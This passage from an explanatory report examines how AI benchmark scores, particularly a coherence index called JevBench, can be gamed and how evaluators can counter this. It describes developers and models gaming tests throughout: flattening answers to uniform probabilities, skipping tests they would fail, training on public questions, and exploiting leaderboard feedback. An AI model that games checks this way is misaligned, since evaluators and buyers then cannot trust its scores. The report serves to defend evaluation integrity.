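A clear case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several variants in private, publish the best score and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by independent random errors, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the best one's lead can be genuine, but readers can't tell how much without knowing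 how many variants the company tested.

The same study found that access to the Arena's data gave some companies another advantage. Even limited additional data could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of questions, by up to 112% of its starting score. Companies with more of this data could fit their models more closely to the questions and preferences of Arena users. Publishing every variant's score would fix selective reporting but would not remove this advantage.

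A score can also mislead without anyone trying to raise it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gives contamination as one reason, meaning that models had learned from the tasks' published solutions during training. This can happen by accident, since the solutions are on the public internet and developers train models on much of it.

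The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. A model that failed all of them but solved every other task would score 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so many of the tasks still unsolved may have been ones where passing depended on something other than skill.

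OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. But in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

Contamination and faulty tests affect a coherence index differently. JevBench's coherence checks have no correct answers to memorise, so having seen the questions should help a model less than it does on a programming test. A developer could still train a model to be consistent on those particular questions.

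Faulty coherence tests penalise models that read carefully. If a supposed paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, a careful model should answer differently and will fail the check, while a model that gives uninformative answers passes. Feng had another model review 40 of the rewritten questions. It judged one invalid, a Chinese translation that turned an action into a noun, but he left that question in the benchmark.

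Scores also differ for legitimate reasons. A programming benchmark needs software, called a scaffold, through which the model reads files and runs commands. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the organisation significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 and uses only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own systems. A model could therefore get different scores from Epoch and from its developer even if both tested it properly. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists the hardware it used and says it checked its set-up by reproducing the results that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

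An honest evaluation and a gamed one may use the same set-up, but they differ in whether the developer chose it before seeing the scores, discloses it, and gives it to customers.

### When reusing a public test does little harm

Repeated use of a public test can be less damaging than these cases suggest. For years, researchers developed image-recognition models against the same public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and kept whatever scored best. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models that had done better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, and their lead was usually larger. If they had merely adapted to the old images, their lead should have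 shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably dropped because the new images were slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, likewise found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly on one set of data, while a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper compared the rankings on the two sets.

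The selection calculation helps explain this. With a noise of 2 points, going from 20 versions to 1,000 raises the expected best score by only 2.8 points, and the gain is smaller on a large test because there is much less noise. Real differences between models can easily be larger than this gain.

However, this evidence comes mostly from tests with correct answers and from models that hadn't learned from the test data. A model can hardly improve its score on new photographs without getting better at recognising what is in them, but it can improve its score on a coherence index by hedging, which would also work on new questions.

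Feng ranked the 21 models again on 10,800 tests from the full benchmark that aren't in the short version. The order was almost the same (rank correlation 0.98), so the short version's ranking doesn't depend on its particular questions. If developers start tuning their models to those questions, the two rankings may differ more.

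## Building a score that is harder to game

An evaluator can block some of these tricks by changing the formula for a coherence score. The new formula can combine the checks differently, discount passes that take no skill, bring in correct answers, or replace a hand-picked list of rules with a complete one. None of these changes blocks every trick, and some block one trick but make another more rewarding.

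### Averages and their alternatives

When an index is an average, a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that compare countries, calls this *compensability*. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although life in them would be very different. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

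The table below applies four rules to Feng's published scores. The last column gives the rank correlation between the 21 real models' accuracy and their scores under each rule.

| Rule | Uniform model | Open-Jev-9B | Von 1.3 | JevK5 v0.3 | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five dimensions | 89.4 | 83.9 | 75.9 | 72.8 | 0.64 |
| Average of the fifty checks | 82.0 | 75.1 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 0.78 |
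| Geometric mean of the dimensions | 86.0 | 81.4 | 64.2 | 70.3 | 0.76 |
| Lowest dimension | 47.1 | 50.2 | 16.4 | 43.6 | 0.83 |

Von beats JevK5 only under JevBench's published average. With the geometric mean, Von drops from eighth place to fourteenth, because its low score of 16.4 on probability measure counts for more. JevK5 is also more accurate, at 88.1% against Von's 72.2%. Across all 21 models, the three alternative rules track accuracy better than the published average, though nobody had tuned these models to any of the rules.

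The uniform model still beats every real model under the first three rules. Scoring by the lowest dimension puts seven real models ahead of it, but every model's lowest dimension is probability measure, so this rule ignores the other 33 checks. Open-Jev-9B could fall from 100 to 51 on the choice-set dimension without lowering its overall score.

These rules also change which models gain from hedging with uniform answers. Uniform answers would raise Von's score by 13.5 points under the published average, 21.8 under the geometric mean and 30.7 under the lowest dimension. Open-Jev's score would rise by 5.5 points under the average and 4.6 under the geometric mean, but fall by 3.1 under the lowest dimension. Penalising weak dimensions therefore makes uniform answers less beneficial for the best models and more beneficial for models that are bad at adding up probabilities.

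The same feature also has a benefit, because it encourages developers to work on real weaknesses. The OECD handbook notes that raising one of the first country's scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, while one more point for the second country adds only 4%. Similarly, ten more points on the probability measure would raise Von's average by 2 points and its geometric mean by 6.4.

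### How much compensation to allow

The geometric mean is one point on a scale. Keith-Norambuena (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Justification for Composite Coherence in Event-Based Narrative Extraction*, describes that scale for a different kind of coherence, namely how smoothly one news event leads to the next. His index is √(A × T), where A measures how similar two articles are in meaning and T how similar they are in topic. If A is 0.9 and T is 0.1, the possible ways of combining them give very different results:

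| Minimum | Harmonic mean | Geometric mean | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With balanced scores of 0.6 and 0.5, every method gives a result between 0.5 and 0.6, so the choice hardly matters.

Keith-Norambuena proves that only the geometric mean satisfies all four of these conditions. A zero in either component makes the total zero, the two components count equally, the total equals the component scores when they are the same, and the logarithm of the total splits into a separate term for each component. He presents this as a reason to use the geometric mean where those conditions are wanted, but doesn't claim it is always best. A language model's ratings of overall quality didn't differ significantly between storylines produced by different methods.

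The geometric mean also stops one kind of rescoring from changing the ranking. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.50, just below that of two scores of 0.52. If an evaluator squares every score to punish failures more heavily, the unbalanced pair averages 0.41 and the balanced pair only 0.27, so the order reverses. The geometric mean ranks the balanced pair higher with or without squaring. Loosening a tolerance can still change the ranking, because it changes each check's score by a different amount.

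Applying the veto to single checks would be far too harsh. A geometric mean of all fifty checks would give the uniform model 0, because it fails nine of them every time. But it would also give 0 to 14 of the 21 real models, which Feng's results imply failed all 24 tests in the hardest check, the one on urgency levels.

An evaluator could avoid compensation altogether by counting only which model does better on each dimension. The OECD handbook discusses such methods for goals that shouldn't be traded against each other. Here, these methods would make the problem worse, because the uniform model has a perfect score on four dimensions, so no real model can beat it on more than one.

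Overlapping checks are another problem for any of these rules, because they penalise the same fault twice. Four of JevBench's probability-measure checks compare a yes/no answer with an answer to a multiple-choice or scale question, so they assume that a model treats the formats alike. Two representation checks test that assumption directly. The overlap is only partial, since one version of JevAny-Qwen-4B passes every format test but scores just 38.5% on the group of checks that compares separate answers with combined ones.

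Because many formulas are defensible, a developer could choose the one most favourable to its model. In the OECD handbook's example, an index of technological achievement, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights that experts derived by comparing indicators in pairs. The handbook recommends publishing the range of ranks each country gets under different reasonable choices. Publishing such a range for each model would remove most of the benefit of choosing a favourable formula, but it wouldn't expose the uniform model, which ranks first under most formulas.

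### Discounting lucky passes

Economists who test whether people spend money consistently have long worried about tests that are too easy to pass. In 1987 Bronars proposed simulating shoppers who choose at random and measuring the share who fail the test. This share is the test's *power*.

Consistency tests vary greatly in their power to detect random choices. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) simulated 100 sets of random choices for each participant, and none was fully consistent. But in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022), 96% of 1,000 simulated subjects choosing at random satisfied the simplest version of the theory under test, so researchers learn almost nothing when a real person satisfies it.

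A test is harder to pass by chance when it combines several checks and tolerates fewer errors. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices passed individual comparisons between decisions 6% to 9% of the time, but all four together only 0.05% of the time. With one error allowed, the pass rates rose to 17% to 26% for individual comparisons and 0.4% for all four.

The economist Reinhard Selten turned this idea into a score. According to *Theory as data compression* (2026), his measure is

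m = r − a

where r is the share of observations that fit a theory, and a, the *area*, is the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. A theory that permits everything fits every observation, but its score is 1 − 1 = 0. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that, for spending, the area equals the probability that random budget shares pass the test.

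This correction makes GPT-3.5's consistency index of 0.997 look less impressive. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen et al., 2023), random spending on the same budgets would have scored about 0.72. Subtracting the random score left 0.274 to 0.281 for GPT and 0.244 to 0.266 for human subjects. GPT still did better, but only scores above 0.72 indicated more consistency than random spending.

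The same calculation gives the area of a JevBench check. Suppose a model answers a question and its negation with two unrelated probabilities, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. At a tolerance of t, the pair passes with probability 2t − t², or 9.75% when t is 0.05. The table compares three checks.

| Check | Average pass rate of the 21 models | Random answers | Difference | Uniform model |
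|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question negated with a template | 7.1% | 9.8% | −2.7 | 100% |
| Naturally worded opposite | 42.5% | 9.8% | +32.7 | 100% |
| "A and B" no likelier than A or B alone | 54.8% | 38.3% | +16.5 | 100% |

The models pass the check on "A and B" most often, but they beat chance by a wider margin on natural opposites. On template negations they do slightly worse than random numbers would, because they tend to give similar answers to a question and its negation.

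Selten's measure discourages loosening the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.2, random answers pass 36% of negation tests. If a model's pass rate rises from 40% to 60% when its developer switches from 0.05 to 0.2, its score on Selten's measure falls from about 30 points to 24. If the pass rate were divided by the area instead, a developer could game the score by setting an extremely strict tolerance. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that the ratio r/a can rank a theory that explains few people above one that explains many, as long as random choices rarely fit the first theory. Similarly, a model that passes 2% of negation tests at a tolerance of 0.001 has a ratio of 10, while one that passes 60% at 0.05 has a ratio of about 6.

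### Why subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the uniform model

Bronars's test guards against answers that vary at random, but the uniform model's answers don't vary. Feng's random model scores 34.5. If we subtract that from every total, the uniform model still ranks first, with 54.9.

Subtracting the uniform model's own score from every total is no better, because it leaves the order unchanged. The uniform model still leads, with 0, and every real model has a negative total, from −5.5 for Open-Jev-9B to −32.9 for the lowest-ranked model. The usual correction depends on a mindless baseline being at the bottom of the scale, and here it is at the top.

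*Theory as data compression* also describes a rescaled version, (r − a)/(1 − a), which gives 0 for matching the baseline and 1 for a perfect result. Applying it to each check separately could change the ranking, because it would stretch the scores on some checks more than others. But the uniform model passes 41 of the fifty checks every time, so for those checks a is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

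The uniform model passes all 41 checks, so passing one doesn't distinguish another model from it. Failing one would, but only by showing that the other model is less coherent.

An evaluator could give credit only for the other nine checks, such as merging two options or asking about one option separately. The uniform model would then score 0, and the 21 real models would average 35.5. A model with nearly flat answers would score close to 0, so this removes the incentive to make answers completely flat. The 41 checks would still be useful for finding faults. For example, the models average only 39.5% on a check that rewords "not both A and B" as "not A or not B".

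The nine checks don't catch an answerer that gives every message the same coherent probabilities, such as 40% for billing. A different baseline can. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* also generates random subjects from the choices people actually made, instead of treating all choices as equally likely. An evaluator could adapt this to JevBench by mixing up a model's own answers across messages. Suppose two models answer the refund question and its negation for two customers:

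| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Sums with the right pairs | Sums with the pairs mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the message | 0.80 and 0.25 | 0.30 and 0.72 | 1.05 and 1.02 | 1.52 and 0.55 |
| Model that ignores it | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

Mixing the pairs makes the first model fail and leaves the second unaffected. If the score is the pass rate on the right pairs minus the pass rate on mixed pairs, the first model gets 100 and the second gets 0. Feng didn't run such a test, but it seems feasible because JevBench applies many of its questions to several messages. The test doesn't require known correct answers. A model could still get a high score by basing its probabilities on an irrelevant detail, such as the length of the message.

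### Bringing in correct answers

Detecting a model that responds to the wrong details requires some knowledge of the facts. The simplest remedy is to report the model's accuracy next to its coherence, as Feng does, though readers must then weigh the two numbers themselves. For 18 of the 21 models, another model does at least as well on both coherence and Brier score. The exceptions are Open-Jev-9B, JevAny-Qwen-4B with a pointer readout, and Jebadiah 9B. No real model beats the uniform model on both measures either, because the uniform model has the highest coherence. A reader who looks at its accuracy will reject it at once, but a vendor can leave accuracy out of an advertisement.

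An accuracy floor is stricter, because no amount of coherence can make up for missing it. A floor of 80% would exclude the uniform model and six of the 21 real models. Multiplying coherence by accuracy gives a single ranking without a cut-off. The uniform model would score 35.6, below every real model, though the lowest of those would score only 38.1.

However, neither method stops flattening, which can raise coherence without changing accuracy. The Brier score detects it. In JevBench, this score is the sum of squared errors over all possible answers to a question, and the uniform model gets 0.602. Dividing a model's Brier score by 0.602 and subtracting the result from 1 gives its *skill*, which is 0 for the uniform model and 1 for a perfect forecaster.

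| Score | Uniform model | Open-Jev-9B | Open-Jev-9B, almost completely flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence alone | 89.4 | 83.9 | 89.4 |
| Coherence, with an accuracy floor of 80% | Excluded | 83.9 | 89.4 |
| Coherence × accuracy | 35.6 | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Coherence × skill | 0 | 62.4 | About 0 |

The Brier score works because it is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If an event has a 70% chance and a model answers p, the expected squared error is 0.21 + (p − 0.70)². Answering 0.50 might help on a negation check, but it adds 0.04 to the expected error compared with answering 0.70.

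This product still leaves some room for hedging. Answering 0.67 instead of 0.70 adds only 0.0009 to the expected error, so a developer would gain by flattening the answers slightly if that raised coherence noticeably. Multiplying the two scores also lets high coherence make up for low skill again. A model with a skill of 0.65 and a coherence of 81 would narrowly beat one with a skill of 0.75 and a coherence of 70, although its Brier score would be 40% worse. Requiring a minimum skill would limit this, but a developer could then hedge until the model only just met the minimum.

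Scoring models against official answers introduces its own errors. Feng had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, answer 48 of the questions, and it agreed with the official answers on 41, including only 6 of the 12 scale questions. Feng attributed all seven disagreements to ambiguous wording. The differences of under one percentage point between the most accurate models therefore mean little.

The main attraction of a coherence score is that it doesn't need correct answers. An evaluator who adds them needs them for only some questions, because coherence extends them to others. Suppose the customer did ask for a refund and a model gives that a probability of 0.95. If the model also passes the negation check, it must have given "The customer does not ask for a refund" a probability of 0.10 or less, which is also right. JevBench has correct answers to 1,938 questions, and its full version sends 10,320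 requests, most of them with altered questions. Accuracy on the original questions together with coherence on the altered ones is therefore much stronger evidence than either score alone.

### Changing the facts

An evaluator can also change the message and check that the answer changes with it. If "Please refund my order" becomes "Please replace my order", the probability of a refund request should fall sharply. CheckList, an earlier set of tests for language software, includes tests where a change should move the answer in a known direction.

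JevBench can't do this because it keeps the message fixed and uses no correct answers in its coherence checks. Feng also left out a check that an obviously irrelevant option gets no probability, because of the ban on correct answers. The uniform model would fail that check, since it would give a fifth option 20%. A few checks like this would be easy to add, because an evaluator doesn't need an expert to tell a billing complaint from a request to book a flight.

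Changing the facts catches more kinds of answerer, including one that always gives billing 40% but could easily reject an absurd option. Feng's software writes each message from a list of planned facts, so a developer could adapt it to produce pairs of messages that differ in a single fact. The test should require a minimum change in the answer, because a flattened model could otherwise pass by moving slightly in the right direction, such as from 0.51 to 0.49. A model that only looks for the word "refund" would still pass the simplest of these tests, but it might fail when the customer writes "I don't want a refund".

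### Using a complete set of conditions

When checks are hand-picked, a model can learn the tested rules and break the rest. Andrews would replace these checks with conditions that cover every possible inconsistency in the collected answers, such as requiring that no bettor could use them to guarantee a profit. A developer then can't benefit from choosing or weighting rules favourably, or from small errors that pass individually but add up.

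This approach also catches the uniform model, because a bettor can make a guaranteed profit from its answers about which of four teams owns a request. The profit is 0.25 per unit staked, ten times the profit from the refund pair that narrowly passes JevBench.

A test can be complete only for the questions an evaluator asks. Feng left out questions of the form "Supposing A, is B the case?" because the message may already show that A is false, which makes the question hard to interpret. That is a sensible reason, but in Paleka and colleagues' study of forecasters, the check based on such questions had the strongest correlation with accuracy. A complete test of JevBench's existing answers would still miss the information these questions provide.

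Complete conditions also don't determine how bad a violation is. Suppose a model spends £10 on two kinds of security, one paying £1 if it rains and the other £1 if it stays dry. When rain securities cost £2 and dry ones £1, it buys 4 rain and 2 dry. When the prices are swapped, it buys 2 rain and 4 dry, so both times it buys more of the more expensive security. The CCEI, the index of consistent spending described earlier, is 0.80 for these choices. Andrews proposes another index for decisions under uncertainty, which ignores differences between payouts unless they are large enough. The payouts here differ by a factor of two, and the index is 0.50. Both indices show that the choices are inconsistent, but a developer would prefer to publish the 0.80 because it makes the model look more consistent.

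The alternatives have drawbacks as training penalties. *Money-pump* indices measure how much a trader could extract from the inconsistent choices. They are positive exactly when the choices break the spending axiom, but a tiny change in a purchase can make them jump. Another index depends only on the order of the payouts, so it stays the same until that order changes and doesn't show which way to adjust the choices during training. Andrews designed his index to change smoothly as long as all payouts are positive.

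Some evidence suggests that complete conditions can help with more than coherence itself. Andrews cites a 2026 study in which Aguiar and Kashaev fine-tuned a forecasting model on artificial shopping data that satisfied the axiom. The model became substantially better at predicting what consumers bought. However, it was learning to predict people, whose spending is often roughly consistent, which is a different task from learning to make its own choices consistent.

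A complete test still accepts any coherent set of beliefs, including one that gives billing the same 40% in every message or one that gets every answer the wrong way round. Developers can also pass it easily by using software to replace a model's answers with the nearest consistent ones, as in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. Once they do this routinely, the best coherence scores will all be perfect and will no longer distinguish between models.

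An evaluator could apply the same correction to every model's answers before measuring their Brier scores. Developers would then gain nothing by adding the correction themselves, and the ranking would depend on how accurate the corrected answers were. But unless a product also applies the correction, its customers receive the uncorrected answers, so the evaluator would still have to publish how incoherent those are.

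## Running the test so that its score stays informative

A good formula still gives a misleading score if developers train their model on the questions, skip the ones it would fail, or submit hundreds of versions and keep the one that scores highest by luck. An evaluator can limit these problems by running the test carefully, though most of the safeguards cost money, make scores harder to compare, or make the test less open.

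### Asking related questions separately

A model that sees a question and its negation together can get one answer by subtracting the other from 1, so an evaluator should send them in separate requests. Feng first sends each message with its 8 to 12 original questions and sends the altered questions later. Feng still sends some altered questions together, such as "Did the customer ask for more than £10?" and the same question about £100. A model that reads the whole list could put those answers in the right order without understanding the message.

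Only two of the 21 models read the other questions in a request, and doing so didn't make them more consistent. One of them, OpenThai-SystemOne, bases each answer partly on the questions before it. When a request contained the same question twice, the model passed only 67% of the tests. But a developer could train a model to use the other questions to raise its score.

Sending the original and altered questions in separate requests works only if the server stores nothing between them, since a developer could save earlier answers about a message and adjust later ones to match. An evaluator who runs the model on their own machines can send each question to a different copy. If the model runs on the vendor's server, the evaluator has to trust the vendor not to store answers between requests.

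Some products answer all their questions together, which Feng notes can be cheaper and can help a model interpret them. Testing these products with the questions asked both together and separately would show how much of the consistency depends on seeing them together.

### Frozen public tests and fresh private ones

Feng published JevBench's fixed set of requests. The software stores a hash of the files, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them, and will not run an altered version. Because all models answer the same requests, an evaluator can compare two models case by case. Comparing them this way distinguishes 172 of the 210 pairs of models, while checking whether the models' intervals overlap distinguishes only 153.

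Developers can train on public questions, so Feng also published the program that generates the cases, which lets an evaluator make private ones. The computing for the original data took only about three hours on one graphics processor, but the rewordings need careful review. A language model proposed 1,697 rewordings, and two rounds of review by language models rejected 874 of them. An evaluator who wants new wordings every year has to repeat this work.

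Developers can use the same program to generate as many practice cases as they like, with the same twelve subjects and question templates. New cases from that program can expose a model that memorised particular messages, but not one that learned the templates. The evaluator also needs new subjects and templates to detect the latter.

A private question set also stays private only while the evaluator controls where the questions go. If the model runs on the vendor's server, the vendor can record every question during the first test, so the evaluator should treat the set as public afterwards.

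Developers can use the public set to find faults, and buyers can rely on scores from the private one. To make different private sets comparable, the evaluator can run a few unchanged models on each. If those models score 2 points lower on a new set and a vendor's model scores 9 points lower, the other 7 points need an explanation. The vendor may have trained the model on the earlier questions, but chance also plays a part. A single model's scores on the short and full versions of JevBench differed by up to 2.2 points, although both versions use the same messages.

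### Keeping whole families of checks back

New cases that test the same rules won't show whether a model has learned only those rules. When Paleka and colleagues used one rule to correct forecasts, the forecasts didn't reliably become more consistent with the other rules. A developer who trains on coherence should therefore keep the checks for some rules out of training and use them only for measurement.

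Holding out a whole family of checks is safer than holding out a single one. If a model trains on "Is it false that...", a held-out test that begins "Is it untrue that..." barely differs from what it has already seen.

A held-out rule also shouldn't follow from the trained ones. Suppose a developer trains on two rules: the answer to "Is it billing?" must match billing's share in the multiple-choice question, and the answers to "Is it billing?" and "Is it not billing?" must add up to 1. Together these determine the right answer to "Is it not billing?", so JevBench's check of that answer against the multiple-choice one would add little. The checks on merging and splitting options would be more informative, because neither trained rule specifies how probabilities should change when the options change.

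A held-out family can become less informative if developers check it too often. A team that checks its score on the family after every change, and keeps the changes that raise the score, is also optimising for that family, though more slowly. Developers can use one family to guide their work if they leave another unused until the end.

### Refusals and missing answers

Suppose a model would pass 12 of a check's 24 tests. If it refuses to answer the other 12 and the evaluator leaves refusals out of the score, it scores 100%. Feng's rule against leaving more than 5% of a check's tests unanswered prevents this. On the short version of JevBench, the rule allows one unanswered test per check, so a model could still raise its score from 50% to 52.2% (12 of 23) by skipping one test it would fail.

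NeoHorse-Jev-4B got no overall score under this rule because its server rejects requests that exceed its question limit, which left one check without any answers.

An evaluator could instead count every missing answer as a failure. This would remove even the small gain, but it would also lower NeoHorse's score because of a limit unrelated to coherence. Withholding the score seems fairer when the cause is technical, but counting missing answers as failures seems better when the model declines to answer. Either way, the evaluator should publish the number of refusals.

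### Searching for contradictions

Andrews suggests that a second model could propose new test problems based on the first model's results so far. If the first model handles "Is it false that the incident is over?" correctly, the second could try "Is the incident still going on?" and, if the first model fails, look for similar wordings. A developer can't prepare for such a test by learning a fixed list of problems.

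Feng's software, by contrast, raises an error if anything tries to read a model's answers while it is building the tests, so all models face the same ones. A search aimed at one model finds that model's particular weaknesses but makes its score hard to compare with other models' scores.

The number of contradictions found can also mislead. If a model fails 2% of negation tests, even an unskilled search through 1,000 wordings will find about 20 failures, so evaluators should report how many wordings they tried. Reusing those 20 wordings to compare the model with another would be unfair, because they were selected for making the first model fail. A fairer method is to search equally for failures in every model, then score each model only on the wordings found using the others.

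In the budget tests, the searching model can choose the goods and the wording, but the prices should be drawn independently at random, because Andrews's proof that a CCEI of 1 means full consistency assumes that they are.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a condition in which a valid score should stay the same or stay low. *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims* (Hughes and Nguyen, 2026) uses negative controls to test for a very different property from coherence, signs of consciousness in AI systems. Its approach, called "anti-optimization by default", also includes adversarial controls and several wordings of each question.

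Researchers asked GPT-5.2 Pro three questions about itself in five wordings each, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. As a control, they told GPT-5.2 Pro to play a fully conscious entity. A higher score would have suggested that the test rewards acting. The score fell by 0.011, well within the 0.05 limit they had set in advance.

The test passed this control but had other problems. Hughes and Nguyen made four predictions about what would happen if they changed the temperature, shortened the context, suggested that the model was more or less conscious, or told it to contradict its earlier description of itself. All four failed. GPT-5.2 Pro also graded its own answers, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They gave no overall verdict because they hadn't yet collected ratings from people.

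Their formula can favour a worse answer that never varies, a weakness that matters for coherence scores too. The formula subtracts 0.7 standard deviations from the average grade to penalise answers that depend on the wording. On two of the three questions, GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 0.867 but scored 0.769 after the penalty. A model graded 0.80 on all five wordings would have scored higher, at 0.80, despite its lower average.

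An evaluator can run similar controls on a coherence index by adding "Give cautious probabilities" to the prompt. If the index jumps but accuracy doesn't, a developer could get the same jump just as easily. The uniform model is also a negative control, and JevBench fails it.

### Reporting only clear improvements

Each score that an evaluator reports on private questions gives the developer a little information about them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how to exploit this in a competition with, say, 4,000 hidden yes/no answers. A contestant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions are enough to reach an apparent accuracy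 of 57%, though the contestant would still get 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, limits what the contestant learns. Adapted to a score where higher is better, it works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a margin, such as 1 point.
2. If a new version beats the last reported score by more than the margin, the evaluator reports its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
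3. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the last reported score.

| Version | Actual score | Score to beat | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.2 | | 75 |
| 2 | 75.9 | 76 | 75 |
| 3 | 74.6 | 76 | 75 |
| 4 | 76.7 | 76 | 77 |
| 5 | 77.8 | 78 | 77 |
| 6 | 78.3 | 78 | 78 |

The developer can't tell that version 2 did better than version 3, so they can't accumulate small lucky gains. New best scores also become rare, so the attack soon yields little new information. Among 1,000 random submissions, only about seven set a new best score on average.

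With k submissions and n test questions, the attack can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly grows with the number of submissions. The guarantee weakens if one developer uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

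The margin should reflect the noise in the test, which can be substantial. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimate that selection inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. A practical version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between two versions' scores on the same questions. For the top two models on the short JevBench, that margin would be about 1 point.

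Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and a few of the top ten entries moved by one or two places. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it was needed.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the method assumes researchers care only whether they have beaten their previous best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) supports this with an experiment on AI agents that do machine-learning research. On all eight datasets, agents that were told only whether each attempt was an improvement did about as well as agents that saw full scores. Limiting feedback therefore needn't slow down honest work.

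The Ladder doesn't help against hedging, because the resulting gain isn't luck.

### When developers see several scores

JevBench reports five dimension scores and fifty check scores along with the total. These help developers find faults, but they also reveal more about a private test than the total alone would.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study this problem. When only the total score counts, few versions set a record. When users can weight the criteria themselves, many more versions can be the best for some user, and each one gives the developer new information. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, the number of test questions an evaluator needs grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The number of questions needed levels off at the order of √k for k submissions, whereas a single criterion needs only the order of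 log k.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Their program created thousands of "models" by sending each question at random to one of two real ones, then combined those that got favourable feedback. In one condition, the program received a model's total score only when it set a new record. In the other, it received a model's score on each criterion unless an earlier model had matched or beaten it on all of them. They counted a false winner whenever the final combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

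| Benchmark | False winners, total only | False winners, separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The combination never ranked first on the held-out questions, so all its wins were false.

Allouah and Duchi propose a *Frontier Ladder*, which adds noise to the scores and releases new scores only if they beat earlier ones by a margin under some weighting of the criteria. Suppose the best version so far scores 90 on logical order and 50 on probability measure, and a new version scores 50 and 90. The average is the same, so the ordinary Ladder would report nothing new. The Frontier Ladder would release the new version's scores, and a buyer who mainly needs probabilities that add up would want that version.

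A margin reduces the problem without removing it. When the program was shown only improvements of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 66.8% with separate scores and 8.4% with the total alone. Large enough margins also hid real improvements.

These attacks were deliberate, used up to 32,768 submissions, and targeted benchmarks that have correct answers. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, an evaluator can avoid most of the risk by publishing all fifty check scores for the public set but only the total for the private set.

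### Whether to train on coherence at all

The simplest way to keep a coherence score informative is not to train on it, and a model may become more coherent anyway. Andrews points out that Chandak and colleagues trained the forecasting model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* on the outcomes of forecasts, without targeting consistency, yet it improved on most of the consistency checks. The table gives the changes in violations under Paleka and colleagues' two measures.

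| Check | Arbitrage violations | Change | Change in frequentist violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" within its limits | 0.016 → 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.010 → 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 → 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| "A and B" plus "A or B" equals A plus B | 0.033 → 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| All ten checks | | −15% | −4% |

Training did not reward the model for passing these checks, so the gains are better evidence of real improvement than they would be if it had. But the gains are uneven, with worse results on negation and only a slight overall improvement on the frequentist measure. The study compares a single model before and after training, and the method requires known outcomes, which developers lack in the fields where coherence scores are most useful.

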